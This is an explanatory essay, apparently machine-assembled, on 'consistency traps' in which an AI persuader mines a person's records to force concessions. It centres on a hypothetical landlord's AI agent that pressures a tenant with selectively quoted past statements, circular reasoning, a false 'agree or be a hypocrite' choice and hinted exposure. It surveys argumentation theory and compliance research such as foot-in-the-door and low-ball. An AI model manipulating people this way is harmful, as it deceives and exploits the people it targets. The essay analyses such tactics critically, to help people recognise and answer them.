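# AI persuaders that use a person's own history to force concessions

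## How an argument from someone's past becomes a trap

A consistency trap is an argument that uses selected records of a person's past words or acts to claim that the person must now accept a conclusion or be a hypocrite. People have long set such traps for one another, but an AI system that can read someone's messages, purchases, posts and earlier conversations has more material than a spouse or a political rival, and it could build a new argument for each person it talks to. Here, the persuader is the system making the argument, the target is the person it is trying to persuade, and a record is any stored trace of what the target said or did. The argument is meant to win a concession, which may be a belief, a payment, a signature or the dropping of an objection.

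Most such systems run on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language model is usually called an agent if it can also use tools, such as a mailbox or a tenant database, and take several steps without a human in between.

### Dana's rent

Suppose Dana rents a flat in England. Last year her rent rose 6%, from £1,132 to £1,200 a month, and she paid without protest. Her landlord's AI agent now asks for another 9%, or £1,308 a month, while similar flats nearby cost £1,220. When Dana objects, the agent cites last year's payment, a review in which she called the flat "worth every penny", and a post in which she said people should honour agreements. It argues that she has already accepted the increase in principle, so refusing now would make her a hypocrite.

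There is a known way to work out what the rent should be. *Assured periodic tenancies*, the UK government's guide for tenants in England, explains that a landlord can raise the rent only once a year and must give at least two months' notice on a set form. A tenant who thinks the new rent is above the open market rate, meaning the rent for similar properties in the area, can go to a tribunal. Compared with that rate, £1,308 looks about £88 a month too high. Dana's payment, her review and her post don't affect what nearby flats cost.

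Her "yes" in a chat would not raise the rent by itself either. In its version of *Assured periodic tenancies* for landlords, the government advises them to discuss an increase with the tenant first, and the agent is having that conversation. But according to *Rent increases for assured tenants*, a legal guide by the housing charity Shelter, an agreed increase is binding if it follows a formal notice and is lower than the figure in that notice. The landlord would still gain from an informal concession, because a tenant who believes she has already agreed will probably not go to a tribunal.

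Landlords are already using AI chatbots to manage their dealings with tenants, according to *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026). A case from North Carolina is closer to Dana's. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) relays a local station's account of Laura Mack, who owed $4,000 in rent and received emails from her leasing office giving her until the end of November to pay. An AI agent called Olivia had written them. One email mentioned the hole in her bathroom ceiling, and Mack thought the writer was a member of staff "because all my information was in there". Olivia used Mack's file to sound sympathetic and gave a concession, whereas Dana's agent is trying to extract one, but both agents have access to a tenant's file.

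### From a record to a demand

The agent has to find the records before it can argue from them. The payment is in the landlord's books and the review is public. The post takes more work, because someone or something has to search for it and confirm that the account belongs to Dana.

The agent also chooses which parts of Dana's history to quote. She has presumably said and done many things that touch on money, housing and promises, and the agent quotes three of them. If she also messaged a friend last year to say that the 6% rise hurt, the agent leaves that message out. The selection can mislead even if every quotation is accurate. *Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) discusses a case from the 1996 US presidential campaign, when a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore as saying that there was no proven link between smoking and lung cancer. Gore had said those words in a television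 interview four years earlier, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim with a straight face, and he went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer.

Walton and Macagno also explain that quoting people against themselves works so well because listeners presume a quotation is correct until someone shows otherwise, and the burden of showing it falls on the person quoted. The agent only has to paste a line, while Dana has to remember when she wrote it, what she was replying to and what she left unsaid. The agent has also moved the line into a different discussion, from a review Dana wrote for people choosing a flat to a negotiation over price. In argumentation theory, a commitment is a statement that a person can fairly be held to in a discussion. On Walton and Macagno's account, the commitments of one discussion do not necessarily carry over into the next,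 although anyone who can still cite them can reintroduce them.

The third step, reading a principle into the record, causes most of the harm. The persuader treats one payment by Dana as acceptance of rent increases in general. But people may pay an increase because they can't face moving, don't know about the tribunal, or think that particular rise is fair. Similarly, "worth every penny" in her review presumably referred to the rent she was then paying, and a flat can be worth 120,000 pennies but not 130,800. A later paper, *Quotations and Presumptions* (Walton and Macagno, 2011), connects manipulated quotation with hasty generalization, the fallacy of drawing a broad rule from too few cases.

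In the post about honouring agreements, by contrast, Dana stated the principle outright, but the agent fails to link it to the demand. A duty to honour agreements applies to her rent only if she has agreed to £1,308, which is what the agent set out to prove, so the argument is circular. The link from the payment to the demand is also weak. Even if Dana does hold a view about rents, it could be that they should roughly follow the market, in which case she could consistently pay £1,200 when similar flats cost £1,220 and refuse to pay £1,308.

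Last, the agent tells Dana she must either agree or be a hypocrite. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, uses the question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?", which no one can answer yes or no without admitting to having cheated. Dana's choice works in much the same way, because whichever option she picks, she grants that her past commits her to the increase.

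The argument has three premises: Dana did *x*, anyone who does *x* accepts principle *p*, and *p* requires paying £1,308. The conclusion is that Dana must pay £1,308 or contradict herself. Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that Dana cannot consistently hold *p* while refusing to pay. It does not follow that she has to pay, because giving up *p* would also restore consistency. She needs some further reason, about rents or about fairness, to decide between paying and giving up *p*.

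### The ways out

Arguing from what the other person has already granted is an old and respectable method. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, the philosopher David Hitchcock says the other person can respond by accepting the conclusion, taking back the concession, or challenging the inference. Dana's agent mentions only the first option. In her case, the other two give her at least four ways to avoid accepting the conclusion.

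The tenant can dispute the agent's explanation of why she paid. "I paid because I had two weeks to decide and nowhere to go" is a complete answer to the claim that she paid because she approves of increases. She can also accept the principle but limit it, agreeing that landlords may raise rents, but only up to what similar flats cost. Or she can say that she made a mistake last year by not looking up local rents. Openly withdrawing a commitment in this way is called retraction. The agent's framing makes it look like a confession of bad character, but it is closer to ordinary learning. Finally, she can point out that her circumstances have changed, perhaps because she earns less or the lift has stopped working, so she isn't contradicting herself by acting differently now.

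Questions like these are a standard way to judge such arguments. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) lists what a critic should ask when one party accuses another of acting against their own stated view. Does the evidence show that the person has two commitments that clash in practice? If so, could further discussion resolve or explain the clash? The second question matters a good deal for Dana, because "agree or be a hypocrite" is meant to cut off further discussion.

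The charge of hypocrisy also changes the subject. Similar flats would still cost £1,220 even if Dana were a hypocrite about agreements. The charge resembles tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), a reply to a claim that points to the speaker's own conduct.

Retraction still has consequences. If it had none, arguing with people or relying on them would be pointless. Someone who has acted on Dana's word has a claim against her that a stranger quoting an old post does not. Laura Mack's dispute is about a claim of that kind. According to Landymore, when Mack confronted the leasing office about her eviction notice, the leasing agent told her that the AI had granted the extension by mistake. Dana could also say that an earlier statement was a mistake. But Mack had planned around the date in the emails, and she has gone to court to try to reverse the eviction.

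### Reminders, tailoring and blackmail

Suppose Dana wrote to her landlord in May, promising to pay £60 by the end of June for a window she broke. In July the agent quotes her message and asks for the money. This is an honest reminder, though it uses a record of her past and may embarrass her. The agent doesn't need to read any principle into the message, because it already contains the promise, the amount, the date and the person she promised. She can still reply that she has paid, or that the window was cracked before she moved in.

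Many arguments go further than a reminder and are still fair. If Dana had once written that rents should follow the market, the agent could fairly argue from that commitment by quoting her in full, showing her the figures for similar flats and proposing £1,220. Hitchcock notes that such arguments can go wrong when the speaker credits the other person with a commitment they don't have, draws a consequence that doesn't follow, or treats a conclusion that binds one person as proved for everybody. An argument from Dana's past becomes a trap when the agent makes errors like the first two and also presents acceptance as her only decent option.

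Personalization, which means changing a message according to information about the person who receives it, is different from arguing from that person's past. A persuader that knows Dana is 34, or that she votes Green, might write to her about insulation and to her older neighbour about quiet. This may be manipulative or merely considerate. But the message about insulation doesn't mention Dana's past, so she can find it unconvincing and move on without having to answer an accusation. Knowing how much such tailoring adds to a message's effect therefore doesn't show how hard it is for people to dismiss their own words.

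Blackmail relies on a threat of exposure. If the agent threatened to send Dana's old posts to her employer unless she paid, the pressure would come from what other people might do after seeing them, whether or not the posts contradicted anything. When the consistency trap works, it relies on Dana's own wish to be someone who means what she says, so it could work in a private chat that nobody else ever reads. In practice, the two can overlap. An agent that remarks how odd her complaint would look next to her public review has started to hint at exposure. Walton's 1993 paper treats several fallacies as shifts from one type of dialogue to another, and that remark would be such a shift, from a discussion of what Dana owes to a contest over what she has to lose.

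### What an AI persuader might add

An ordinary person willing to pry could carry out all five steps in an afternoon without AI. Whether AI makes the trap worse depends on a few factors that researchers can observe in experiments and working systems.

One is access to records. Dana may have written the post about agreements under a pseudonym, which until recently would have been fairly good protection against anyone without the time to investigate. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an agent built on language models that linked pseudonymous profiles to real people with high precision, doing work that would take a dedicated investigator hours.

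With chatbot memory, software saves notes on earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. Something Dana typed in March can therefore shape a reply in October. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, warns that these memories can contain psychological inferences, and recommends that systems show users their own explicit statements separately from the system's interpretations. A note reading "tenant accepts increases" would be an interpretation, and an agent that treated it as a record would already have taken the third step of the trap before the conversation began.

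*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for insurance sales with a memory built for persuasion, close to Dana's file but for premiums instead of rent. Simulated customers renew their motor insurance every year, and the selling agent has a "concession memory" of each one. This memory logs the opening price, the discounts the customer asked for, the agent's offers, the final counter-offer and the outcome, along with a language model's summary of which concessions worked.

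The system's design is more relevant to Dana's case than its test results are. With a small language model as the seller, the full system's replies scored 4.10 out of 5 for persuasive appeal, compared with 2.54 without the concession memory. But removing any other part of the system lowered the score about as much or more, so the drop doesn't show that past bargaining is especially persuasive. Another language model gave the scores, and no real customers bought anything. Kirti and colleagues list six persuasion strategies for their agent. One is tailoring the appeal to the customer's attributes, but none involves telling customers that what they agreed to last year binds them this year.

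Speed and cost matter because they affect who becomes a target. Dana's landlord wants to raise her rent by £108 a month, or £1,296 a year. Few letting agents would read through years of a tenant's posts for that, and fewer still would do it for every tenant in the building. But if a search costs pennies and finishes while Dana is still typing her objection, it can be worth running even for a small rent increase. Ordinary tenants could then face the kind of search through their past statements that politicians have long faced from opponents and most tenants have not.

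A human who has heard "that isn't what I meant" twice will often let the matter drop, out of tiredness or tact, but a program can produce another record each time Dana tries to get out of the argument, for as long as she keeps reading. This could plausibly wear people down or put them on their guard, and it is hard to guess which without evidence.

The best way to find out is a randomized trial. Researchers assign people by chance to receive, for example, a message built from their own records, a general message or no message, so that any later difference between the groups comes from the treatment and not from who received it. Researchers have run a number of randomized trials of AI persuasion, but most of those that tested personalization gave the AI people's demographics or stated opinions, not a file of what they had done. These trials are therefore better evidence about the message on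 insulation than about the one that quotes Dana's review.

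## The smoker who warns against smoking: when past conduct counts as an argument

A father tells his son not to smoke because it is addictive and bad for his health. The son answers that his father smokes too. Logic textbooks use exchanges like this one to teach the tu quoque fallacy. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives a version in which the son adds, "You don't have the right to lecture me."

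The evidence that smoking harms people comes from the health of a great many smokers, and it would be the same if the father had never smoked. If the son concludes from his father's habit that smoking is safe, he is mistaken.

But the son hasn't said that smoking is safe, and Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, doubted that people often reason so crudely. She distinguished two arguments. In the crude one, a man doesn't follow a principle he advocates, so the principle is false. In the more plausible one, he doesn't follow it, so he apparently doesn't take it seriously, so other people needn't take his advocacy of it seriously either. Govier admits that a critic could challenge each of these steps, but the conclusion is only that his advocacy doesn't at present give others a reason to follow the principle, which may still be true.

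One of her cases comes from Calgary, where the city's outdoor workers went on strike for seven weeks in 1978. They settled for a raise of 7.5% to 8% after aldermen told them that wages had to stay down to control inflation. A year later the same aldermen voted themselves a 48% raise. This told the workers nothing new about what causes inflation, but it showed them how little the aldermen worried about it when setting their own pay.

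### What "you too" can fairly attack

The son may be questioning his father's sincerity. People rely on advice because they take it to be what the adviser really thinks, and conduct that regularly contradicts the advice is a reason to doubt that. Aikin limits this charge. One lapse isn't enough, since a vegetarian who once ate ribs at a famous barbecue may be weak-willed and still mean what she says. The circumstances must also be similar. A child who complains that his father stays up late overlooks that adults need less sleep. Finally, the conduct must be the person's own, as an adult, and fairly recent. An atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind, which is normal.

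Sincerity matters less when the listener can check the evidence. If the father hands over a medical report, the son can read it. Aikin replies that hypocrisy is still a warning sign, because an insincere speaker may have picked the evidence to suit the conclusion. The reply seems right when the listener has to trust an expert, but much weaker when the listener can look up the answer in ten minutes.

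"You don't have the right to lecture me" is a different complaint. It concerns what philosophers call standing to blame, which is whether one person is entitled to criticize another for a particular fault. Someone can lack standing while saying something true. The son could believe what his father says about the harm to his lungs, and believe that he is sincere, and still resent a scolding from a man who makes an exception for himself. Govier describes the gut reaction to such lectures as sometimes close to rage. But if the father has lost the right to reproach his son, that doesn't give the son a reason to smoke, and the son's doctor could make the same reproach. The father arguably keeps the standing to warn, too, because he knows what giving up smoking is like.

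The reply can also suggest that the advice is too hard to follow. If people with the means and the motive to live by a rule don't manage it, perhaps nobody can. But failure has other explanations. Aikin discusses the complaint that Al Gore flies around the world to warn about global warming, and compares Gore to a passenger in a train robbery who says that everyone should rush the robber. The passenger isn't a hypocrite for declining to do it alone. Sometimes the conduct even supports the advice, and Aikin calls turning the charge around in this way "tu quoque judo". For example, the father said that smoking is addictive, and his inability to stop is evidence that he was right.

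In a related reply, the circumstantial ad hominem, the listener cites the speaker's interests rather than his inconsistency. ("Ad hominem" is Latin for "to the person", and some writers, including Walton, also use "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency.) If the father sold nicotine patches, his son could mention it. Dana could mention that the agent asking her for £1,308 works for her landlord. The agent's figures might still be correct, but Dana has good reason to check nearby rents herself.

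### Using conduct to make someone accept a claim

In all these cases a critic uses someone's conduct as a reason not to accept that person's claim. In a consistency trap, the persuader instead uses a person's conduct as a reason why that person must accept a claim. Suppose a tobacco company's chatbot tells the father that he has smoked for twenty years, that he evidently thinks the pleasure is worth the risk, and that he therefore can't object to a cigarette kiosk beside his son's school. The chatbot has attributed a view about pleasure and risk to him because he smokes, then drawn a conclusion about kiosks from that view.

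Whether the kiosk should open depends on what it would do to the children, and the father's behaviour doesn't settle that any more than it settles whether smoking is harmful. The son can raise a doubt about his father's word without knowing why his father smokes, but the chatbot's trap depends on the reason, because a man who has tried to quit six times hasn't shown that he thinks the pleasure is worth the risk. A trap built on conduct has to assume that conduct reveals what people are really committed to, an idea Aikin calls "Actions Speak Louder than Words". He treats it as a weak point even in ordinary charges of hypocrisy, since people can sincerely hold a view and fail to live up to it.

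The fair uses of "you too" mostly don't apply to Dana either, because all she has done is decline to pay. Her sincerity would matter if she were asking someone to take her word for something, and her standing would matter if she were blaming someone. For example, if she had accused the landlord of breaking his promises, the agent could reasonably bring up promises she had broken.

### Locke's method and Hamblin's commitment store

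"Ad hominem" used to mean arguing from what the other person has already granted. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), described it as a way "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". Later textbooks used the term for personal attacks instead, which has caused confusion ever since.

Locke's phrase does not specify what counts as somebody's principle or concession. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin gave an exact answer for a simple model of conversation. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton 2011) sets out the rules. Two speakers take turns, and each has a commitment store, a list of the statements that speaker is committed to, which both can see. Speakers add a statement to their own store by asserting it or by agreeing to it after the other has made it. Hamblin's definition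 of commitment also covers whatever clearly follows from these statements. Saying "No commitment A" removes statement A from the speaker's store. A speaker who hears "Why A?" has to assert A again, withdraw it, or support it with a statement B and the claim that B implies A. If a store contains both A and its opposite, the other speaker can say "Resolve A", and the owner must withdraw one of the two.

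*The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) illustrates the last rule with a short comic dialogue. One speaker asks another whether he ever answers a question. He says he never does, and this statement is added to his store. She asks whether that was his answer to her question, and he agrees that it was. His store is now inconsistent, because he has answered at least one question. When she points this out, he retreats to "Well, sometimes." He could also have kept his general claim and withdrawn the other statement, by saying that his "no" had been a refusal and not an answer. Under Hamblin's rule, he must give something up but can choose what.

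A commitment in this sense doesn't have to be a belief, because the store records what people have said and agreed to, and people often agree to things for the sake of argument. More importantly for Dana, a speaker's commitments come from moves in the conversation itself. Her rent payment wasn't a move in any conversation, and her review and her post were part of other conversations. In Hamblin's model, the landlord's agent can't simply add them to her store. It would have to ask whether she accepts, say, that tenants should pay what similar flats cost, and she could say no.

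### Commitments that nobody has voiced

Hamblin's rules may be too generous. Walton objected in his 1993 paper that they let a player answer "no commitment" to every question. Real people also hold one another to things they have never said outright. In one of Walton's examples, a man called Smith has often told his wife that family comes before work. When their daughter falls ill at day care and he wants to stay in a business meeting to finish a deal, his wife tells him that he doesn't practise what he preaches. She infers from his conduct that he is more committed to his job than to his family, which is a fair point to raise.

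Walton and Krabbe developed this idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They divide a person's commitments into a light side, which holds what the person has openly said in the dialogue, and a dark side, which others can only infer from the person's background, behaviour and remarks elsewhere. People may not know their own dark-side commitments. Krabbe says one benefit of a good discussion is that it can bring them out.

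The formal rules for doing so are rather alarming if the persuader is an AI. In some of Walton's games, if a player says "no commitment" to a statement on the dark side of his own commitment set, the statement moves at once to the light side, where his opponent can use it as a premise. Walton calls this device a "commitment extractor". Krabbe mentions a possible further rule that would stop players from retracting such a commitment for the rest of the dialogue. In Dana's case, the landlord's file on her looks a lot like a dark-side set and the landlord's agent like an extractor.

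The resemblance is misleading, though. The games stipulate that a definite list of dark-side statements exists, so a denial can be checked against it. Nobody has such a list for Dana. The file contains things she did and wrote, and a person or program has to guess from these what she accepts. Walton suggests testing a guess by asking the other person whether they are committed to the statement. If Dana says no, her answer conflicts with the agent's theory about her.

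The two authors also worked out when people may take a commitment back. Krabbe starts from two sensible intuitions that conflict. It is maddening to argue with someone who grants a premise and then withdraws it after seeing the conclusion. But someone who never retracts anything isn't a reasonable partner either, since a discussion can only succeed if one side gives up its thesis or the other gives up its doubt. So he lets the rules vary with the kind of conversation and the kind of commitment. A speaker who asserts something must defend it if challenged, whereas a concession only lets the other side use it as a premise. A speaker who withdraws one reason generally loses the other reasons that worked together with it. But she doesn't have to justify withdrawing an assertion, because she is giving ground. Dana could take back "worth every penny" on these terms without explaining herself, although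 she would lose any argument of her own that rested on it.

Walton turned the theory into patterns of argument, or schemes, each with critical questions for testing arguments that use it. *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, is a large collection of these schemes, two of which matter here.

| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
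| Argument from commitment | What a person said or did shows a commitment to A. People committed to A are generally committed to B as well. | The person is committed to B. | What is the evidence for A, and does any evidence point the other way? Is this case an exception to the link between A and B? |
| Argument from inconsistent commitment | A person has indicated a commitment to A. Other evidence shows that the person is not really committed to A. | The person's commitments conflict. | What is the evidence on each side? How does it prove a conflict? |

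Both conclusions describe the state of one person's commitments, and neither implies that A or B is true. A persuader setting a trap usually insinuates that further claim.

### Is it always a fallacy?

van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2003), in *More about Fallacies as Derailments of Strategic Maneuvering*, accept that pointing out an inconsistency can be a sound and even very strong move. They keep the name "tu quoque" for the cases that go wrong. In their theory, argument is a procedure for resolving a disagreement, and an inconsistency matters only if it occurs within one and the same discussion. People adopt starting points so that a particular discussion can get going, and they are free to start the next one from the opposite assumption.

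Two exchanges count as one discussion if they aim to settle the same disagreement, follow the same rules, and share their other starting points, and if the person accused of inconsistency had the same position and role in both. A newspaper article and a letter replying to it a week later can qualify. It is harder to establish what someone's conduct commits them to than what their words do. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold that an action commits someone to a statement only if both parties agree that it implies the statement, though they add that outside agreements, such as contracts, often settle in advance what an action commits people to.

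This rule looks too strict for some purposes. If a politician argues for a tax in one town and against it in the next, the fourth condition seems to excuse him because he took the two positions in different places. His voters would still want an explanation because they have to rely on his word, and the accounts by Govier and Aikin explain this better. The strict rule seems about right for a tenant and her landlord, because neither needs to trust the other's general character to find out what flats cost.

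Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, instead distinguishes two uses of "you said the opposite before." It is legitimate as an objection that asks someone to make their position coherent, but it always fails as an argument that the present claim is false, because the contradiction doesn't show which statement is false. Hitchcock argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that a fallacy is by definition always a mistake, so a move that is sometimes legitimate can't be one.

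Much of this disagreement is about what "but you smoke" is supposed to show. None of these writers argues that it shows smoking is harmless. Aikin's version, that the advice is too hard to follow, comes closest to being an objection to the advice itself, but it needs a premise ruling out addiction, weakness and every other reason people don't do what they recommend.

Lumer was responding to Colin Anderson, Scott Aikin and John Casey, who had defended a variant of the argument about what a person would say or do in another situation. A persuader with a profile of Dana could easily claim that she would charge £1,308 herself if she owned the flat. Lumer points out that this is risky, because the other person can immediately deny the claim and has more authority about herself than the accuser does. Dana might also cheerfully admit it. Owners like high rents, which is one reason tribunals look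 at the market instead of asking them.

### How reasonable it sounds to other people

Researchers in Amsterdam have measured how reasonable people without training in argumentation find such replies. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports the first experiment, in which 92 secondary-school pupils, most of them 16 or 17, read 48 two-line exchanges and rated the second speaker's reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The exchanges were set at home, in politics or in science. Twelve of the replies were sound, and the other 36 were personal attacks of three kinds. In one domestic example of tu quoque, someone advises a partner to eat less chocolate, and the partner replies that the adviser's own tummy is getting bigger and bigger.

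Pupils rated the reasonableness of direct attacks on the person at 2.91 on average, and circumstantial attacks at about 3.9. Tu quoque replies averaged 4.45, just on the reasonable side of the midpoint, and sound replies averaged 5.29. Pupils judged tu quoque unreasonable only in scientific discussions, where they had read that the aim was to get closer to the truth.

One of the sound replies also relied on past conduct. A speaker says his driving is fine and he can be trusted with the car, and the owner answers that he has borrowed it twice and damaged it both times. His record is direct evidence because his claim is about his driving. The same record would be irrelevant if he had said that the car needed new tyres.

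van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2011), in *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*, list eight replications, including studies in the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. The average for tu quoque ranged from 3.82 to 4.54, and for sound replies from 4.88 to 5.26. In a further experiment, 56 pupils gave their own ratings and also guessed how friends or relatives would rate the replies. Tu quoque averaged 4.46 across the two tasks and sound argument 4.86, and the difference was not statistically significant.

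Many people, then, consider "you too" a more or less fair reply, at least outside science. This could help a persuader, since a target who thinks the charge is fair has less reason to dismiss it. But the pupils were judging other people's exchanges, so their ratings show how reasonable the move sounds to an onlooker, not how often it makes anyone give in. Nobody confronted them with their own records or asked them for money, and the replies they rated were reasons to reject a claim, whereas a trap offers reasons to accept one. Pupils in the first experiment were also told to assume that both speakers were telling the truth, which Dana can't safely assume of an agent that chooses which of her messages to quote.

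### Dana's three records and a signed clause

Applied to the payment, the first critical question is whether any evidence points the other way, such as a complaint to a friend about the increase. Although Aikin designed his requirement of regular conduct for charges of hypocrisy, it is also useful here, because going along with one increase isn't a habit.

In a negotiation, Walton notes, a commitment is a sacrifice of goods or money that one side makes in the hope of reaching a deal, not a claim that something is true. This better describes what Dana did when she gave up another £68 a month and kept her flat. The agent would be right to produce the payments if she now claimed that she had never accepted £1,200, but she hasn't claimed that.

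The review is an assertion, so it is fair to ask her to stand by it. If she argued today that the flat had always been a dump, the agent could quote "worth every penny" and ask what had changed. But the agent's argument fails on the second critical question, because thinking the flat is worth its rent doesn't mean she owes a higher one. People usually buy things because they think them worth more than the price. Someone who would have paid £4 for a £3 coffee doesn't owe the café another pound. The review also fails van Eemeren and Houtlosser's conditions for belonging to the same discussion.

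Her post about honouring agreements passes the first question and fails the second, because she hasn't agreed to £1,308.

Dana can refuse £1,308 without contradicting herself, even if she paid £1,200, liked the flat at that price and believed in keeping agreements. The agent could still try the scheme for inconsistent commitment and allege that these records, taken together, clash with her refusal, but it would be wrong. Lumer's request for coherence is legitimate when there is an incoherence, and the agent hasn't found one in Dana's position.

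Now suppose Dana had signed a lease with a rent-review clause, a term that fixes in advance how the rent will change, and it set a 9% increase for this year. The clause would commit her because it is the kind of outside agreement van Eemeren and Houtlosser have in mind, where both sides settled beforehand what her signature would mean. The agent would not have to read a principle into it, since the clause already states the increase, the date and who has to pay. There would also be an agreement for her post to apply to. To refuse, she would have to show that the clause didn't cover this case or that something had released her from it.

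In England, rent-review clauses have had no effect in tenancies like Dana's since May 2026 under the Renters' Rights Act 2025, and landlords must use the formal notice instead. She and her landlord could still have a real argument about whether she ought to keep a promise that the law no longer enforces.

Even where such a clause is valid, the tenant's post about honesty adds almost nothing to it. Someone who had signed the same lease but never written about honesty would owe the same £1,308, because the obligation comes from what the tenant and the landlord agreed and doesn't depend on whether the tenant is consistent.

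### What a contradiction leaves open

The agent might have found a better argument. Suppose Dana had written earlier in the same negotiation that tenants should pay any increase up to 10%, and now says she shouldn't have to pay £1,308, a 9% increase. Both statements concern the same rent and they can't both be right, so she has to revise at least one of them.

Lumer counts five ways of dealing with such a clash. Dana could give up her refusal and either keep the 10% rule or leave it undecided. She could drop the rule and either go on refusing or leave open whether to pay. Or she could give up both, and conclude that the rule is wrong but that £1,308 happens to be fair for this flat. The contradiction is equally good evidence for all five.

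She needs to know something about rents to choose between them. If similar flats cost £1,220, the 10% rule looks like a careless remark, and she should probably drop it. If they cost £1,350, the same two messages might reasonably lead her to pay.

Locke noticed the limit of the method when he described it. He wrote that another man isn't right just because he has shown me that I am wrong. Being shown my error may make me readier to receive the truth, but the truth has to come from proofs and arguments, "and not from my shamefacedness, ignorance, or error".

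## The lawn sign and the reminder of hypocrisy: how far past commitments move people

A bad argument based on someone's past can still get them to give in. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people's past actions influence their later ones, mostly without asking whether they should. They call a past act or pledge a "commitment" if it makes a later matching act more likely. Dana's rent payment might be a commitment in this sense, even though it doesn't oblige her to anything in an argument about next year's rent.

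Isenberg and Brauer (2022) review techniques that get people to take a small first step so that they will later agree to something more demanding, as well as techniques that remind people of their values or past behavior. A consistency trap is closer to a reminder, but the most famous experiments are about first steps.

### The lawn sign

In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser report two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller asked women a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list every product. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call.

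In the second experiment, a researcher went door to door asking people to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small "Be a safe driver" sign two weeks before. Three other groups had signed a petition about safe driving, accepted a small sign about keeping California beautiful, or signed a petition about keeping California beautiful. In each of these groups, 47% or 48% agreed to the large sign. The percentages are rough because each group in the experiment had between 19 and 25 people.

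Signing a petition about litter doesn't commit anyone to anything about road signs, and nobody told the residents that it did. A stranger from a different organization asked them about the big sign and didn't mention the earlier favour. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had helped once came to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. They called the technique foot-in-the-door.

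The low-ball is a related technique from the car trade. Burger and Caputo (2015) describe a salesperson who agrees a price with a customer, then claims to discover that the owner would lose money, so the car will cost $500 more. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the technique by telephone in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance* (1978). They told some students first that a psychology experiment would start at seven in the morning. Of these, 31% agreed to take part and 24% turned up. Other students learned the starting time only after they had said yes. When the caller then asked whether they would still come, 56% said they would and 53% did.

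A student who agreed to take part in an experiment could then refuse a 7 a.m. start without contradicting himself, but the earlier agreement seems to have made withdrawing harder. A landlord's agent could try the same tactic by agreeing to a rent of £1,220 in a chat and asking for £1,250 an hour later.

The "four walls", an older sales method on Isenberg and Brauer's list, is closer to a consistency trap. The seller asks questions that almost anyone would answer yes to, such as whether education matters and whether good books help children learn, then presents buying an encyclopedia as following from those answers. The seller has to get the answers during the visit, but a persuader with access to records may find them already written down.

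### Hypocrisy in the shower room

Induced hypocrisy is an experimental method in which people argue for a standard and are then reminded of times they broke it. Elliot Aronson and his colleagues devised it to promote condom use, which most students already favoured in principle. In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994), Jeff Stone and colleagues had some of their 72 students record a speech about condoms for high-school pupils. Some students also recalled occasions when they hadn't used one. Afterwards everyone could buy condoms at a large discount.

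Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, studied showers because they could observe them directly, whereas it is hard to check what people do with condoms after buying them. During a drought, a researcher posing as a member of the campus water office stopped 80 women on their way from the swimming pool to the showers. Some only answered questions about whether they always turned the water off while soaping and whether they sometimes lingered longer than necessary. Others only printed their names on a flyer urging people to take shorter showers, which ended "If I can do it, so can you!" The hypocrisy group did both, answering the questions first. A second researcher, who didn't know which group each woman was in, timed their showers in the communal shower room with a waterproof stopwatch.

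| What participants did | Bought condoms | Average shower | Turned water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urged others and recalled own lapses | 83% | 221 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Recalled own lapses only | 50% | 248 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Urged others only | 33% | 241 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Neither | 44% | 302 seconds | 7 of 20 |

The condom result is clear, for a small study. The shower result is weaker than its reputation. Women in the hypocrisy group showered for 81 seconds less than the untreated women, and that difference was statistically significant, but the overall test across the four groups was not. The hypocrisy group also didn't differ reliably from the women who had only signed the flyer or only answered questions, and all three of those groups turned the water off equally often. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that just signing the flyer or answering the questions may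 have made people feel slightly hypocritical. Any conversation about saving water may also remind people to save water, an explanation they argue against but admit they can't rule out.

The swimmers supplied the evidence of their own inconsistency, but an experiment in Perth, Western Australia, came closer to a persuader using a record of what someone has said. Kantola, Syme and Campbell (1984), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Energy Conservation*, studied 272 households with ducted air conditioning and above-average electricity use. They told one group that its high consumption conflicted with the attitudes to conservation it had expressed in an earlier survey, and gave it feedback and tips on saving power. Another group got feedback and tips but was not told of any inconsistency. The first group saved the most electricity in the first two weeks. In the next two weeks, it did better only than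 the control group.

So an outsider can change what someone does, at least for two weeks, by showing them that their recorded conduct contradicts their recorded words. But Kantola and colleagues asked people to do something they had said they believed in and that would lower their bills.

### Why an earlier act has any pull

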